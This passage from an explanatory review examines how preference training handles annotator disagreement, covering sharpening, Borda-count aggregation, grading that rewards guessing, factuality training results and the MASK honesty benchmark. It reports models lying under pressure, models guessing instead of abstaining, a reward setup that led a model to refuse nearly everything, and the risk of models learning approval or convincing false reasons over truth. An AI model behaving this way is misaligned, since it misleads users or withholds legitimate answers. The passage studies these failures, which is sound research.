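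Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of annotators prefers answer y in such a two-way comparison, the best policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β),

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Slocum and colleagues, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the annotators' shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table gives the results for a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer.

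| Annotators who prefer the answer | Probability of giving it, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | more than 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | more than 99.9999% |

For a plain fact that annotators judge independently, 98 percent may be closer to the truth than 60 percent. But developers choose β to control how far training moves the model, not to reflect how accurate annotators are, so any match is a coincidence.

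Sharpening can also bring back the contradiction in the clinical trial example, where two thirds of the votes support p ("the trial was randomised"), two thirds support q ("deaths fell"), and one third support c ("both are true"). If developers train on separate comparisons for each claim with β = 0.1, the best policy asserts each of p and q 99.9 percent of the time and c 0.1 percent of the time.

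The starting model can affect the result more than the annotators do. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers starting models that give one answer 99 percent of the time. If that answer denies the claim, training with β = 0.1 on the 60–40 preference for asserting the claim raises the probability of asserting it only to about 37 percent. Without the penalty, the starting model doesn't matter, because the best policy is always to give the highest-scoring answer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. If several answers tie for the highest score, giving only one of them is still optimal, according to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025).

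These formulas describe the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach. There is some evidence of the predicted overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show whether disagreement among annotators caused the change.

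Slocum and colleagues propose controlling variety separately from closeness to the starting model. Their method adds a second setting, α, which replaces β in the exponent of p. With α = 1 and a starting model that gives each answer equal probability, the trained model produces each answer as often as the annotators chose it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this method, and its answers were more varied and its calibration on multiple-choice tests was better than with DPO. The best results came from settings that still favoured the majority somewhat, possibly because some disagreement in the training data was noise. If 60 percent of annotators label a claim true, even a model that matches them perfectly will produce "true" in 60 percent of samples instead of producing "probably true".

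### The voting rule inside preference learning

When there are more than two possible answers, the reward model's ranking of any two also depends on the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference learning from annotators with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit them.

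A Borda count can reverse a majority. Suppose 60 annotators prefer "yes" to "no" and 40 prefer "no" to "yes". If developers add a clumsier version of the "no" answer, which everyone ranks just below the original "no", the original "no" wins the count.

| Answer | Preferred to "yes" | Preferred to "no" | Preferred to clumsy "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "no" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
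| clumsy "no" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now scores "no" highest, although 60 percent of annotators still prefer "yes" to either alternative. Conitzer and colleagues think this kind of problem matters for chatbots because two candidate responses are often nearly identical.

The same rule determines whether a model learns to hedge. Suppose the three options are "yes", "probably" and "no", and the 40 dissenters rank them "no", "probably", "yes". If the other 60 all rank them "yes", "probably", "no", the averages are 60 percent for "yes", 50 for "probably" and 40 for "no". If 20 of those 60 instead rank "probably" first and "yes" second, "probably" wins with 60 percent and "yes" gets 50. Training produces a hedge only if enough annotators who accept the claim also prefer cautious wording. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that annotators often prefer confident,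 fluent answers to hedged ones, which suggests that flat answers will often win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone can't always show which answer annotators value most on average, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer. It doesn't record whether a dissenter had found the decisive evidence, either.

Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Judging answers by the bottom of the predicted range reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. For contested facts, the same approach might favour answers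 that few annotators strongly reject, such as carefully hedged ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Making the aggregation rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the aggregation rule openly. Besides training the reward model on combined rankings, as described in the first section, they suggest three other places for an explicit rule.

- **After predicting individual ratings.** A model learns how people with different characteristics rate answers. Developers then combine its predictions for a representative sample of the population and use the result as the reward.
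- **Instead of reinforcement learning.** A simulated vote picks the winning answer to each prompt, and developers fine-tune the model to imitate it.
- **When a user asks a question.** The system generates many candidate answers and holds the simulated vote on the spot.

The choice of rule matters. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners.

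An explicit rule for combining rankings may not preserve disagreement. If 60% of people rank "yes" above "no" and the majority decides, the reward model learns only that "yes" ranks higher. Fitting the individual comparisons would have limited the gap between the two answers' scores to 0.41, but with a single combined ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Training on combined rankings can therefore make a model more confident than ordinary training does, although people can at least see and criticise the rule.

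For the last two proposals, Conitzer and colleagues also suggest voting rules that select several winners, which the system could present as a list of typical answers. Users would see both readings of the "most states" claim, but for the capital of Pennsylvania they would see a common mistake listed beside the correct answer. These proposals have no experimental results, so their effects on truthfulness are unknown.

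### Grading that rewards guessing

A model that has learned to express doubt may stop doing so if developers select models by accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

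A penalty for mistakes changes whether a model should answer or abstain. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model that is 60 percent sure should answer, for an expected score of 0.2. With a penalty of 3, its expected score would be -0.6, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust.

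On a test of 4,326 factual questions, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Each model then answered twice and abstained if its answers conflicted. This reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy, which would discourage developers from using the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same method improved scores at every penalty.

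A model that says "true" in 60 percent of samples is also useful with this method, because its two answers would conflict 48 percent of the time and the system would then abstain. In the other 52 percent of cases, the system would still answer without expressing uncertainty.

### Whether training for factuality works

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, provides direct evidence on training with automatic factual labels. The researchers could not fully reproduce any of the five published methods they tried. When they applied each method to the same 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, none clearly improved it overall, and two reduced its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 42 percent to 23 and 17 percent.

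Results on 1,000 short factual questions show how the methods changed the model's willingness to answer.

| Model | Declined to answer | Correct overall | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81% | 3.4% | 18% |
| FLAME | 85% | 3.2% | 22% |
| FactAlign | 81% | 3.2% | 17% |
| KnowRL | 82% | 3.2% | 18% |
| FactGRPO | 41% | 5.2% | 9% |
| FAITH | 0% | 4.9% | 5% |

FactGRPO uses the reward described in the first section, which gives credit for confirmed claims and for detail. After this training, the model guessed far more often and was right slightly more often overall, so accuracy alone would show an improvement, but its answers were only half as reliable. The reward also gives credit for true claims that don't address the question. Such claims appeared in about two fifths of the biographies from every method that wrote at length, so FactGRPO's reward didn't create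 the problem, but it didn't discourage it either.

FAITH trained a model on short reference answers, and the biographies it wrote when asked contained only 0.6 checkable claims on average. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a mistake, so declining has the highest expected score whenever the model's confidence is below two thirds, including in the 60 percent case. Some training runs led the model to refuse nearly everything.

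The researchers trained one fairly small model once with each method, often with less training than the original projects used. The methods might help more with larger models or longer training. But the results show that the details of a reward can affect hedging more than factual knowledge.

### Separating belief from assertion

Accuracy tests can't show whether a model says what it believes. The MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues was designed to measure this. Each of its 1,500 examples has a factual proposition, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. The researchers ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicts a belief it expressed consistently elsewhere.

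Ten leading models tested in early 2025 lied on between 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so knowing more facts doesn't make a model more likely to state them under pressure.

Later honesty scores also vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45 percent for its own model and 88 percent for gpt-oss-120b. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's internal activity while it wrote raised its score from 54 percent to between 76 and 81 percent. So honesty can change a lot without new factual labels.

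None of these tests compared models trained on different kinds of label, so the link from label to honesty remains an inference. MASK also leaves out subjective and widely debated claims. It would reveal little about a model that learned a 60–40 split by sampling. Such a model would give the same answer to three neutral questions only 28 percent of the time, so MASK would usually classify it as having no belief. MASK also wouldn't count a reply such as "some people say" as a lie, because it states no clear position.

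### Whether labels teach truth or acceptance

Every target discussed so far depends on what annotators accept, so training might teach a model to predict their approval instead of the truth. Suppose a project labels 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong because of shared misconceptions. A model that always says what is true matches 95 percent of the labels, while one that predicts the annotators perfectly matches all of them. The two models give the same answers on the other 950 claims, so the loss favours the one that predicts the annotators.

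Random mistakes are less of a worry. If an annotator clicks the wrong button, nothing in the claim predicts it, so a model can't learn the mistake as a general rule. A model can learn annotators' misconceptions and their preference for confident wording, because these are predictable.

It may also be easier for a model to learn to say what is true than to learn exactly where annotators go wrong, since pretraining has already given it a lot of factual knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites research in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This counts against the idea that human labels simply make models repeat popular errors, but it doesn't show whether the models learned to say what is true or what annotators believe, because the annotators presumably rejected those misconceptions too.

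Estimated truths correct for careless annotators but not for misconceptions that most annotators share, so the worry remains. Test questions and expert answers help more because they add information from outside the vote.

Recorded reasons also help when someone checks them, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. But if developers reward a model for reasons that annotators find convincing, without checking those reasons against the evidence, the model may learn to write convincing reasons for false claims.

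### What developers' rules say

Published rules don't fully determine when a model should decline to answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking doesn't settle what a model should do when it is 60 percent sure. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, answering scores 0.6 on average. The model should therefore answer if declining scores 0.5 and decline if declining scores 0.75.

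Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should assert only what they believe, with calibrated uncertainty. A model that asserts a claim in 60 percent of conversations and denies it in the rest would break that rule. Saying "probably true" would follow the rule only if the evidence, and not just the vote, made the claim probable. For the "most states" claim, a model could follow the rule without choosing a side by reporting how many governments have criticised the Security Council and explaining that people disagree about whether that amounts to "most".
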